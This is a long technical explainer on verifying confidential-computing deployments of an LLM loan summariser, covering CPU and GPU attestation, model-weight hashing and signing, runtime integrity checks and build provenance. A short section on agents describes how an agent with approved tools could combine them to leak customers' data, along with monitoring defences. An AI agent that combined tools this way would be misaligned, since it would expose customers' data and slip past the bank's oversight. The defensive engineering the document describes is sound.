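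The bank can lose this protection if, like many cloud services, it places a load balancer, which spreads requests across several servers, in front of the application. If the load balancer decrypts the traffic, the provider can read the loan files before they reach the protected machine. To benefit from attestation, the bank has to keep the traffic encrypted until it is inside the confidential virtual machine. Even then, an intruder who breaks into the virtual machine before it requests a report can obtain a valid report containing the intruder's own key.

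The bank should also check whose machine it is, because anyone with a copy of the approved image could rent similar hardware and produce the same measurement. The copy would run the same code, but its owner might be able to give it different settings. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point about office laptops, where an employer wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The bank could give each of its servers a separate credential and require it along with the measurement.

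### Who should check the evidence?

The bank can use an existing verifier instead of writing its own. Microsoft offers its cloud customers one called Azure Attestation, and Intel has offered one called Trust Authority. The bank can also run open-source software such as Trustee, which Schambach and colleagues use to check confidential virtual machines.

The cloud provider's service is usually the easiest to set up, but a provider that also runs the verifier has a conflict of interest, because it gives the bank a signed statement that its own server is in order. RFC 9334 allows this, since one organisation may hold several roles.

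Such a check can still catch an intruder who has altered one server, or an employee who controls the servers but not the attestation service. It gives little protection if the provider is dishonest, if a court orders the provider to cooperate in secret, or if an attacker has taken over both the servers and the attestation service. Even a provider that doesn't intend to deceive has a commercial reason not to report its own failures.

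Using the chip maker's service doesn't require the bank to trust another company, because the bank already relies on the chip maker's hardware and certificates. It also separates the verifier from the provider. But the chip maker has a conflict of interest when it decides whether a flaw in its firmware is serious enough to make its customers' machines fail verification. Any outside verifier also learns which software versions the bank runs, which would help an attacker who obtained the verifier's records.

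If the bank runs its own verifier, it can set its own rules but has more work to do. For SEV-SNP, it has to keep a trusted copy of AMD's root certificate, check whether AMD has revoked any other certificates, and raise the minimum firmware version when researchers find flaws. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that makes attestation tools, note that the format of the firmware version differs between processor families. A verifier that misreads the version could accept a vulnerable machine.

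If the verifier ran on an ordinary virtual machine in the same cloud, the provider could alter its answers. The bank can instead run it in its own data centre or in a confidential virtual machine. ENCLAVEX takes the second approach. Its attestation service runs in protected hardware, and users check the service's own evidence before giving it their rules and keys. Somebody has to make that first check independently, but it covers one small service that changes less often than the loan summariser.

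Even with its own verifier, the bank would still depend partly on the provider. If the provider supplies the virtual firmware, the bank needs a reference value for it. If the bank accepted the provider's value, it would be trusting the provider for the first software that runs in the machine. It would be better to have the firmware's source code and build instructions, so that the bank or an outside auditor can calculate the value.

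The bank has good reason to run the verifier itself, or pay a company independent of the provider to run it, for a system that influences lending decisions. The provider's service may be enough for a marketing chatbot. If the bank uses that service for something more important, it should at least keep the original signed evidence so that an auditor can check it without relying on the provider's result.

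## How does the proof reach the GPU and the model?

The loan summariser does most of its arithmetic on a GPU, and SEV-SNP and TDX do not protect the GPU's processors, memory or firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the CPU treats every attached device as untrusted. This works for a disk, because the virtual machine can encrypt data before storing it and the disk never has to read it. But a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, and in its ordinary mode the cloud provider's administrators can read and change its memory from the host machine.

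The processor's launch measurement would be the same whether the hypervisor attached a GPU with current firmware, one with a known flaw, or one in ordinary mode. The GPU therefore has to sign its own evidence.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version of this in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. It works only with a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines.

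The evidence depends on a device identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it. The GPU then combines a built-in secret with the firmware's measurements to produce an attestation key, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it. A program in the virtual machine can then check the GPU:

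1. **Certificates.** The program follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. **Revocation.** It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates is no longer valid.
3. **Report.** It sends a nonce and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records, which cover firmware and configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions.
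4. **Reference values.** It downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for those versions. These are signed files that list the approved measurements.
5. **Comparison.** If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that the GPU runs customers' programs only after this check succeeds.

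NVIDIA runs separate online services for manifests, revocation checks and verification, according to its *Architecture Overview*. The bank can run the verification program on its own machines, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. It can't easily calculate the reference values itself, because most of the firmware is closed.

This dependence can also cause outages. Intel (2026) warns that its combined check of processor and GPU returns an error if NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable. If the bank's key service waits for that result, the bank could not start new servers while NVIDIA's service is down, although those already running would continue.

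### The encrypted link

The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU establish a shared secret and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for an H100. Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, the virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides count messages, so decryption fails if the host resends an old one.

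Confidential mode also blocks most of the host's access to the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers on an H100, about 8% of reads returned a value in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 1,042 fields remained readable, and NVIDIA has not fully documented their purpose.

The researchers found weaknesses in the link. The contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but details such as their position in the queue were not, and a malicious host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers could not fully examine the path that carries most of a model's data, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They tested a single H100 and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

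Sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its memory. *C8s* (2026), a design for running Kubernetes on confidential machines, describes GPU memory as encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is not encrypted and that the later Blackwell generation adds this protection. The bank should assume that the H100's memory is unencrypted. Protecting the data would then depend on the GPU's access controls and on the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package, an attack that NVIDIA did not design the H100 to stop.

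### Tying the two reports together

In Intel's combined check, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it all to Intel in one request. Intel verifies the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's signed response in its own result.

Both reports can contain the same nonce even if they come from different servers. As with the fake loan summariser, a dishonest provider could pass the nonce to an approved GPU in another building while the real service ran on a different GPU.

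The program that collects the evidence can close this gap because it runs in the virtual machine that has the encrypted session with the GPU. It should check that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of that session. It can then hash the GPU's report together with the nonce and its own TLS key, and put the result in the 64 bytes that the processor signs. This is a standard method, according to Asad and colleagues. As before, the launch measurement has to cover this program.

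Alternatively, the approved virtual machine could check the GPU itself and load the model only if the check passes. The bank would then only need to verify the processor's report. But if the rules are part of the measured image, the bank has to approve a new image whenever it raises the minimum GPU firmware version.

The bank should also find out how much of the GPU's report its verifier can check. When Schambach and colleagues tested an H200, the open-source verifier Trustee supported only some of the GPU's measurements, so they checked only those.

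### Several GPUs in one server

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the bank would have to split the model across GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in the server | Up to eight |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
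| Traffic between processor and GPU | Through bounce buffers | Through bounce buffers, or a direct encrypted link on compatible hardware |

On Hopper, the bank would have to rent the whole server to use more than one GPU in this way. According to NVIDIA, the evidence then covers the server's four NVLink switches as well as its GPUs. Somebody with physical access could still try to read the unencrypted traffic between the GPUs and the switches.

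Blackwell encrypts that traffic and makes it possible to share a server. The provider can divide a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, as *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes, but the groups share switches that the provider manages. The customer can verify each GPU and see whether the connection is healthy, but the evidence does not yet cover the provider's switch-management program, its settings or the routing tables. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the customer has to trust the provider to route data correctly.

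Newer hardware may narrow this gap. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Rubin generation as supporting confidential computing, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the NVLink 6 switch and several network cards. A switch's evidence would still not cover a management program running on the host.

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer models, offer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes identifying them by tiny differences in how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. The pattern stayed stable on one GPU through six hours of heavy use, and a classifier told that GPU apart from a second one every time. However, the two GPUs were different models, so the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. The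 method also can't show which firmware is running.

### Hashing 140 GB of weights

None of this GPU evidence identifies the model. The GPU section of Intel's sample result includes firmware version, driver version and debug status, among other things, but has no field for the model's weights, which reach the GPU as ordinary data. To identify the model, a program in the virtual machine has to hash the weights before they are sent to the GPU.

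Hashing the bank's 140 GB model takes 70 seconds at 2 GB per second, but the speed varies a good deal with the software and the disk. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashing a 15 GB model took about 27 seconds. At that rate, the bank's model would take more than four minutes.

If the bank's model comes in 30 files, called shards, the program can hash several at once, provided the disk can supply the data fast enough. It then lists every file's name and hash in a manifest and hashes the manifest. The final 32-byte hash changes if anybody alters, adds, removes or renames a file.

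A hash tree lets a program check smaller pieces of the model. The program divides the weights into blocks, hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one value remains. The bank's model would have 140,000 blocks of 1 MB each, and a plain list of their hashes would take about 4.5 MB. With a tree, a program can check any block against the final value using at most 18 other hashes, or 576 bytes. This is useful when each GPU loads only part of the model.

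The provider controls the disk, so it could replace a file after the program hashes it but before the program loads it. To prevent this, the program should copy the file into protected memory, then hash that copy and send it to the GPU.

### Signatures from the publisher

The hash shows that the bank loaded the file it approved. The bank needs the model developer's signature to check whether that file came from the developer.

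The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing. The developer hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), developers can sign with an ordinary key, with a key that has a chain of certificates, or "keylessly" through the open-source project Sigstore, which ties a short-lived key to an online identity.

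*Sentry* (2025), a paper on a system for checking models and datasets on GPUs, describes how Sigstore packages a signature. A statement records the model's hash, an envelope adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the public key or certificates needed to check the signature.

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way. A signature protects the bank only if someone checks it, and checking is less advanced than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organisations still have to set up the check on downloaded models themselves. One Kubernetes add-on can verify a model's signature before a program starts, but only for programs that an engineer has labelled.

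Publishers also need to sign the files that accompany a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files, which people often edit after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the whole package and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

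The publisher's signature also stops matching once the bank changes the model. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to four, for example, shrinks the 140 GB model to about 35 GB and changes every hash. The bank could sign the new files, but an outsider would have to trust the bank's claim that they came from the original.

### PAL\*M

PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al., January 2026) is designed to provide evidence of such changes. It runs the operation inside a confidential virtual machine, hashes the inputs and outputs, and has the processor sign the record.

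| Operation | What the evidence identifies by hash |
|---|---|
| Training | Settings, model design, tokenizer, training data and finished model |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Starting model, tokenizer, settings, type of change, any adapter or dataset, and resulting model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test data and score |
| A reply in a chat session | Prompt, conversation history, tokenizer, model and reply |

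If the operation used a GPU, the record also includes the GPU's evidence. A regulator can check the record later without receiving the bank's loan files or model weights. Records can also form a chain. One could link the publisher's signed model to the bank's quantized version, and another could link that version to a particular loan summary.

PAL\*M builds on an earlier system, Laminator, which used Intel's SGX to provide similar evidence for classifiers. Laminator kept the whole computation inside one SGX enclave on the processor, which is impractical for large language models because they need GPUs and often more data than fits in protected memory.

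Training programs usually leave a large dataset on disk and read its records in random order. The provider could alter a record at any time, so PAL\*M has to hash each one as the program reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order, so PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime.

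In a toy version with the prime 97, suppose three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385 in any order of multiplication, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97. If the provider changes the second record so that it hashes to 8, the product is 440 and the remainder is 52. PAL\*M also includes each record's position in its hash, so the provider can't return record 9 when the program requests record 4.

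Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX and one H100. They report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, though some of their detailed results are slightly higher. They calculate overhead as a share of the total time with PAL\*M, whereas the table below compares each total with the time for the same task on the same protected hardware without PAL\*M's measurements. The first, second and fourth rows use datasets left on disk.

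| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| 50-prompt chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |

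The overhead for a single prompt looks high because PAL\*M took 27 seconds for hashing, almost all of it for the model. The 50-prompt chat needed only about one second more. If a service hashed its model once and then answered thousands of requests, the added time per request would be very small. Simple operations on large datasets can still be much slower. Calculating statistics for a collection of books took 74% longer when the data stayed on disk, though the bank would need to do this only once per dataset.

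The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to check that a dishonest provider could not forge or replay the evidence. The result depends on assumptions, including that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware is trustworthy. They exclude physical attacks, such as swapping the GPU, and attacks that infer secrets from timing or similar clues. Their formal analysis also treats the virtual machine and GPU as already joined, so it doesn't test the link between them. They leave training across several machines for future work.

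PAL\*M's evidence can show that a bank trained a model on a particular dataset, but not that the dataset was accurate or free of poisoning.

### Services that let users check the software

Apple built attestation into Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. When Apple announced the service in June 2024, it promised to publish every production software image and record its measurement in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can attest that they are running software listed in the log, and outside researchers can inspect the published images.

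In its announcement, Apple described the images as including the operating system, applications and other executable code. It did not list model weights, so the announcement alone does not show that a user can verify which model answered.

Even if a hosting company attested to a hash of its weights, a bank that had never seen the weights could tell only whether they had changed.

### What does the protection cost?

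*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. The protected runs used both TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Each pair of runs used the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, unpatched software | 1 | 34–39% |
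| Answering requests, patched software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10–13% |

MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion parameters. The test closest to the loan summariser had an input of 4,096 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and an output of 1,024. In that test, protection added 3.9% overhead on eight GPUs. Most individual results could be off by about two percentage points.

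The GPU's arithmetic barely slowed down, and the extra time came from communication. Submitting one piece of work to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One model needed about 185 submissions for each step in generating text, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by submitting many pieces of work together.

The unpatched software also waited for each result to come back through the bounce buffer before starting the next step. The patch moves this copying to a separate worker so that the GPU can keep working. Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it slowed their shared operations by about 10%. Splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs limits the traffic between them.

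NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports similar results on newer B300 GPUs, with losses of 1.0 to 7.5%. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in reporting low losses. The bank should repeat the test with its own software, especially because the patches that the single-GPU results depend on are not yet standard.

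Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. But loading the model takes longer. In different tests, the encrypted link to the GPU carried 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with about 52 without protection. At those speeds, copying 140 GB of weights to a single GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about three. If hashing adds another 70 seconds, a bank that starts extra servers at busy times has to start them a minute or two earlier.

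## Does the proof still hold after hours of running?

Suppose the loan summariser's server passes every check at nine on Monday. At eleven an engineer installs a new package to fix a bug. At two someone replaces the LoRA adapter, and at four an intruder exploits a flaw in the inference server and alters its memory. When the bank asks for new evidence at five, the server's report still passes because it has the current nonce, a valid signature and the same launch measurement as at nine.

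Much of what companies sell as runtime attestation likewise reports how a machine started, not its present state. Thijsman and colleagues note that cloud customers can often see little or none of the code running inside a confidential virtual machine. Before buying such a product, the bank should ask which of Monday's three changes would alter the evidence.

### Repeating the check

The simplest improvement is to repeat the check and tie access to it. Each time the server passes, the key service gives it a short-lived credential for the loan database. A server that fails or stops answering loses access when its last credential expires. This works better for a database login than for a decryption key, because the bank can't take back a key that the server has already copied into memory.

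Repeating a launch-time check would not catch any of Monday's changes, but it would catch a server that restarted with different software. It also lets the bank withdraw an approval. If researchers find malware in an approved image, the bank can delete the image's reference value, and every server running the image will fail its next check.

### Logging each file before it runs

To detect the eleven o'clock package, the server has to measure software as it loads. Linux can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs, IMA hashes its file, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register, as measured boot does for the kernel.

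Keylime, an open-source attestation system, checks that log from another machine. The bank gives Keylime's verifier an allowlist of file paths and approved hashes, and the verifier regularly requests the server's log and a signed quote. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests testing this by running a harmless script that isn't on the list. The verifier reports the unlisted file, marks the server as failed and stops polling it. By then the script has already run, because IMA in this mode records files without blocking them.

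The log can reveal programs that a later snapshot of the disk would miss. An intruder who runs a program and deletes it a minute later can't remove its log entry without causing a mismatch with the register. But Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that the log does not guarantee a file's current state. IMA is also part of the Linux kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can stop it from measuring anything.

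IMA's settings determine what it logs, and Keylime's sample settings would miss much of the loan summariser. They cover programs, shared libraries and kernel modules, but skip the file system that containers normally use. If the bank runs its inference server in a container, the server would not appear in the log. The log would also miss most Python package files, because Python reads them as text and Linux doesn't treat them as programs. It would have missed the malicious .pth file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 for the same reason. The bank can set IMA to log files that are only read, including weights and adapters, but the allowlist then has to cover many more files.

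The performance overhead seems small. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) found no noticeable slowdown in compiling the Linux kernel while IMA measured every program and every file that the administrator account read. Keylime detected violations in under a second and could then revoke the server's network and disk encryption keys.

Keylime was designed for TPMs and has no specific support for confidential virtual machines. To use Keylime in one, the bank would have to run a virtual TPM in protected memory and tie the TPM's key to the processor's report.

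### How long can a change go unseen?

Suppose the bank checks each server every ten minutes, and the log covers the changed file. If an intruder runs an unapproved program one second after a check, the verifier won't detect it for almost ten minutes. If changes are equally likely at any moment, the average delay is five minutes. At six loan files a minute, the altered service could produce up to 60 summaries before the bank noticed.

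The intruder may keep access longer than that. If each credential lasts 12 minutes to allow for a slow check, one issued just before the change still works for two minutes after the failed check, unless the bank revokes it.

The table shows how much verifier time shorter intervals between checks would require for 100 servers. It assumes that each check takes a verifier process one second, a cautious estimate given the 2019 result.

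| Interval | Longest delay | Average delay | Checks per day | Verifier processes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 14,400 | 1, busy 17% of the time |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 144,000 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 864,000 | 10 |
| 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | 4,320,000 | 50 |

By default, Keylime's verifier checks a server every two seconds but checks its boot record only once, according to the *Configuration* guide. Keylime also has an experimental mode in which servers send in their own reports, every 60 seconds by default. According to Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*, the verifier marks a server as failed if no report arrives within five times the verifier's own interval, or ten seconds by default. With both defaults, the verifier would mark a healthy server as failed between reports, so the bank has to change one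 of them.

The computing power needed for frequent checks is probably a smaller problem than the risk of outages. If checks run every ten minutes and credentials last 12 minutes, the service can survive a verifier outage of about two minutes at the worst moment. If the bank cuts both to a few seconds, a brief network fault could lock out all 100 servers. Frequent checks mainly limit how long an intruder can stay. Even checks every two seconds are too slow to stop theft, because malware like LiteLLM's can send out a password almost as soon as it starts.

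### False alarms after updates

Suppose the servers automatically install a security fix for an encryption library. The new library's hash isn't on the allowlist, so Keylime marks all 100 servers as failed within seconds. If the bank has set failures to trigger key revocation, this legitimate update stops the loan summariser from working.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail Keylime's checks. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection, and reported that generating the allowlist dynamically reduced both problems.

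The bank can do this by installing updates only from its own copy of the package repository. Keylime has a tool that builds an allowlist from such a repository, so the bank can approve the new hashes before any server installs the updates. The bank should keep the old hashes on the list until the last server has updated, then remove them. But the allowlist would also include the hashes of any malicious release that the bank had copied into the repository.

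Another solution is for the Linux distributor to sign every file. The verifier can then accept any file with a valid signature, and updates no longer need new hashes. But an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so an intruder could put it back.

A server that has run an unapproved file keeps failing attestation until somebody approves the file or restarts the server, because nobody can delete the file's entry from the log. Restarting the loan summariser means loading and hashing 140 GB of weights again. If this happens often, staff may be tempted to exclude whole folders from checking, and attestation would then miss any file an intruder ran from them.

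### Read-only images

The bank could avoid most of these alarms by forbidding changes to a running server. It would build one read-only image containing the operating system, the inference server and every package. Linux can check each block of the image against a hash tree as it reads the disk. If the launch measurement covers the tree's root hash, it also covers every file in the image, including Python packages.

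The engineer could not install the eleven o'clock package on such a server. They would have to build a new image, have it approved and restart the servers in turn. Updates take longer, but the bank approves one value per image instead of thousands of file hashes.

Most services still need some writable storage. The documentation for Kairos, an operating system built around read-only images, shows how to use Keylime to measure files in the part of the disk that persists between restarts. The bank should also block programs in writable folders from running, so that an intruder can't add one there and run it. A read-only disk does not protect against the four o'clock attack, which changed only memory.

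### PS-UIE: blocking unapproved programs

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a system that checks programs inside a confidential virtual machine before they can run. It uses an AMD SEV-SNP feature that divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, and Linux runs below it and cannot change the monitor's memory.

1. A program asks Linux to run a file, load a shared library or make part of its memory executable.
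2. Linux pauses the request and passes the details to the monitor.
3. The monitor reads the code from memory and hashes it.
4. It looks up the hash in a signed policy and allows or refuses the request.
5. It logs the decision and extends a register in a virtual TPM, which also runs at the highest level.

The bank can later request the log and a signed quote, as with Keylime. Each policy has a number that only goes up, so an intruder can't reinstall an old one. The monitor can also record without blocking, which would let the bank find gaps in its policy before a missing hash stops the service.

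Mao and Chang built a prototype and measured the delay on individual operations, with blocking turned on.

| Operation | Time compared with no checking |
|---|---|
| Starting a 4 KB program | 1.11 times |
| Starting a 1 MB program | 9.19 times |
| Loading one shared library | 1.71–3.29 times |
| Loading 16 shared libraries | 2.54–2.60 times |

An optional filter lowers the figure for 16 libraries to about 1.3 times, but it does this by quickly rejecting files that are certainly not approved, so it would not speed up the approved libraries that the bank uses.

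These delays occur when code loads, so on an inference server that runs for days, they should occur mostly at startup. Startup could be slow, though, because some AI libraries are hundreds of megabytes, while the largest file tested was 1 MB. The tests did not include an AI service.

PS-UIE also depends on Linux to pass each request to the monitor. An intruder who takes over the kernel can't forge the monitor's approval, but could run code without asking for it. The checks cover compiled programs and libraries, so an altered Python file would pass. The system also blocks code that a program generates in memory. This stops a common kind of attack, but it also prevents just-in-time compilation, which some AI software uses to run faster.

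### Looking for changes in memory

An intruder can alter the kernel's memory without changing any file. Pendergrass and McGill (2013) described a technique, developed with the US National Security Agency, for finding such changes by periodically measuring the state of running software. Such measurement is harder in confidential virtual machines because they block the hypervisor's access to memory, which security tools traditionally used to inspect it from outside.

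*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts the inspection into the trusted software that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. In tests on Arm's simulator, it detected a real rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's activity. RealmEye can also schedule its own scans at secret times, so that a dishonest cloud provider can't warn the intruder to restore the kernel's memory just before each scan.

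### Recording the path a program takes

An intruder can also misuse approved code without changing it, so every hash still matches. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. If a flaw lets the intruder overwrite that address, the program jumps somewhere else in its own code. The intruder can chain such jumps to make the approved instructions do something they were never meant to do.

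Control-flow attestation is designed to catch this. Engineers prepare a map of every jump the program may legitimately make. While the program runs, a tool records the jumps it takes, and a verifier compares the record with the map. Researchers introduced the method in 2016 with C-FLAT, a system for small embedded processors.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to programs that use a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one would produce far too much data. But it runs them in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore makes one record for each warp, and separate records when its threads take different branches.

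The design also records which GPU program the processor launched, the point in the processor's code where the launch occurred, and the settings used. If an attacker made a robot run an approved navigation model instead of its obstacle detector, only the launch record would show the switch, because both models are genuine and each follows its own execution map.

The researchers, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They recorded either every function call on the GPU or every block (a short run of instructions with no jumps inside it). Their test programs were eight AI models for tasks such as recognising images, and SPECaccel, a standard set of scientific programs.

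| Test | Slowdown, recording functions | Slowdown, recording blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models | 1.9–6.9 times | 15.5–120 times |
| SPECaccel | 1.2–113 times, mean 26.7 | 2.4–128 times, mean 39.3 |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate, which is fair for an image classifier that still handles 82 images a second, but few banks would accept it on rented GPUs. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. CPUs have hardware that can record jumps with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

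In a security test, WarpGuard detected an attack that overwrote a return address on the GPU. The prototype collected records from the main processor without checking them and left the launch records for a person to inspect, so the tests support only the GPU part of the design. An attacker who controls a GPU program might also be able to erase its records before the processor collects them. Frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU programs while running, and a map prepared in advance can't include those programs.

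Even a perfect version would probably miss the two o'clock adapter swap. A language model generally runs the same GPU programs whatever its weights are, so a different adapter of the same size would leave the same path. To catch the swap, the bank could require every new adapter to go through the program that hashes the weights. That program would extend a register with the adapter's hash before loading the adapter, so the swap would appear in the next report.

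### Agents that change their own tools

All these methods compare a running system with something the bank approved beforehand. Suppose the bank turns the loan summariser into an agent that can search credit records, load tools from outside servers and write short Python programs to check an applicant's figures. If the agent writes 200 programs a day, each will have a new hash. A file log would either raise 200 alarms a day or record only that Python ran, depending on its settings.

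The bank could insist on a fixed set of tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that the launch measurement can include the whole set if it is known before the agent starts. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check just before each run that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses to run the agent if any differ. The check runs in ordinary software within the same process, so it lacks the hardware signature that would convince an outsider. It also doesn't recheck any agents that the request reaches later.

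An agent limited to a fixed set of approved tools could still combine them in harmful ways. For example, it could leak data by using one tool to read customers' files and another to email them. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls this the composition problem. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a related problem: access rules normally depend on their author being able to list every possible action in advance, but an agent chooses its own actions.

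Some researchers therefore check behaviour as well as code. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) vets each tool before admitting it, then decides during the task whether the agent may use it. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on 16 tools, eight of them malicious, and on 20 tool-use scenarios. With all its rules, it judged every scenario correctly, but it did much worse without its rules about combining tools and matching declared behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised task.

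Because the bank can't approve every program its agent will write, it can instead approve the environment where those programs run. It could run each program in a fresh, isolated environment with no passwords, no network access and only the figures it needs, and include that environment in the measured image. The evidence would then show the limits on the agent's code, but not what the code did within them.

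## How is the inventory checked against the running system?

The bank's AIBOM gives a hash for every package in the loan summariser, but the server's attestation report contains one launch measurement for everything loaded at the start, not the individual hashes. To check the AIBOM against the report, the bank needs a record that connects the packages to the finished image and another that connects the image to its measurement.

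| Record | Who makes it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM | The bank's engineers | Each component to its version and hash |
| Build record | The bank's build service | Source code and components to the finished image |
| Reference values | The bank's engineers and the hardware makers | The image and firmware to the measurements they should produce |
| Attestation evidence | The server's hardware | The actual measurements to one server |

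### Build records: in-toto and SLSA

Many build records use in-toto, an open-source framework. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as producing a signed record of each step in a process. Each record contains hashes of the step's input and output files, so a verifier can check, for example, that the packaging step used exactly the files the build step produced.

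An in-toto statement has a subject, a type and details. A shortened one for the loan summariser, with invented values, could look like this:

```
SUBJECT
  Name        loan-summariser-image 2.0
  SHA-256     5c2e...77b1

TYPE          SLSA build provenance

DETAILS
  Builder     Example Bank build service
  Source      loan-summariser repository, commit e41b7d0
  Inputs      example-server 0.14.2, SHA-256 83fb...270c
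              page-tools 2.4, SHA-256 c618...4f0a
```

The subject is the file that the statement describes, and a verifier uses the type to interpret the details. Other types of statement can carry test results or an entire SBOM. The build service signs the statement, so nobody can later attach it to a different image.

How far the bank can rely on a build record depends on how well the build service protects it. SLSA's *Security levels* grades this from 0 to 3:

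| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform makes and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The build platform is hardened | Against tampering during the build |

SLSA 1.2, the current version, added a separate set of levels for how a project controls changes to its source code. A working draft also lists levels for dependencies and for build machines that attest to their own software, but these are not yet approved.

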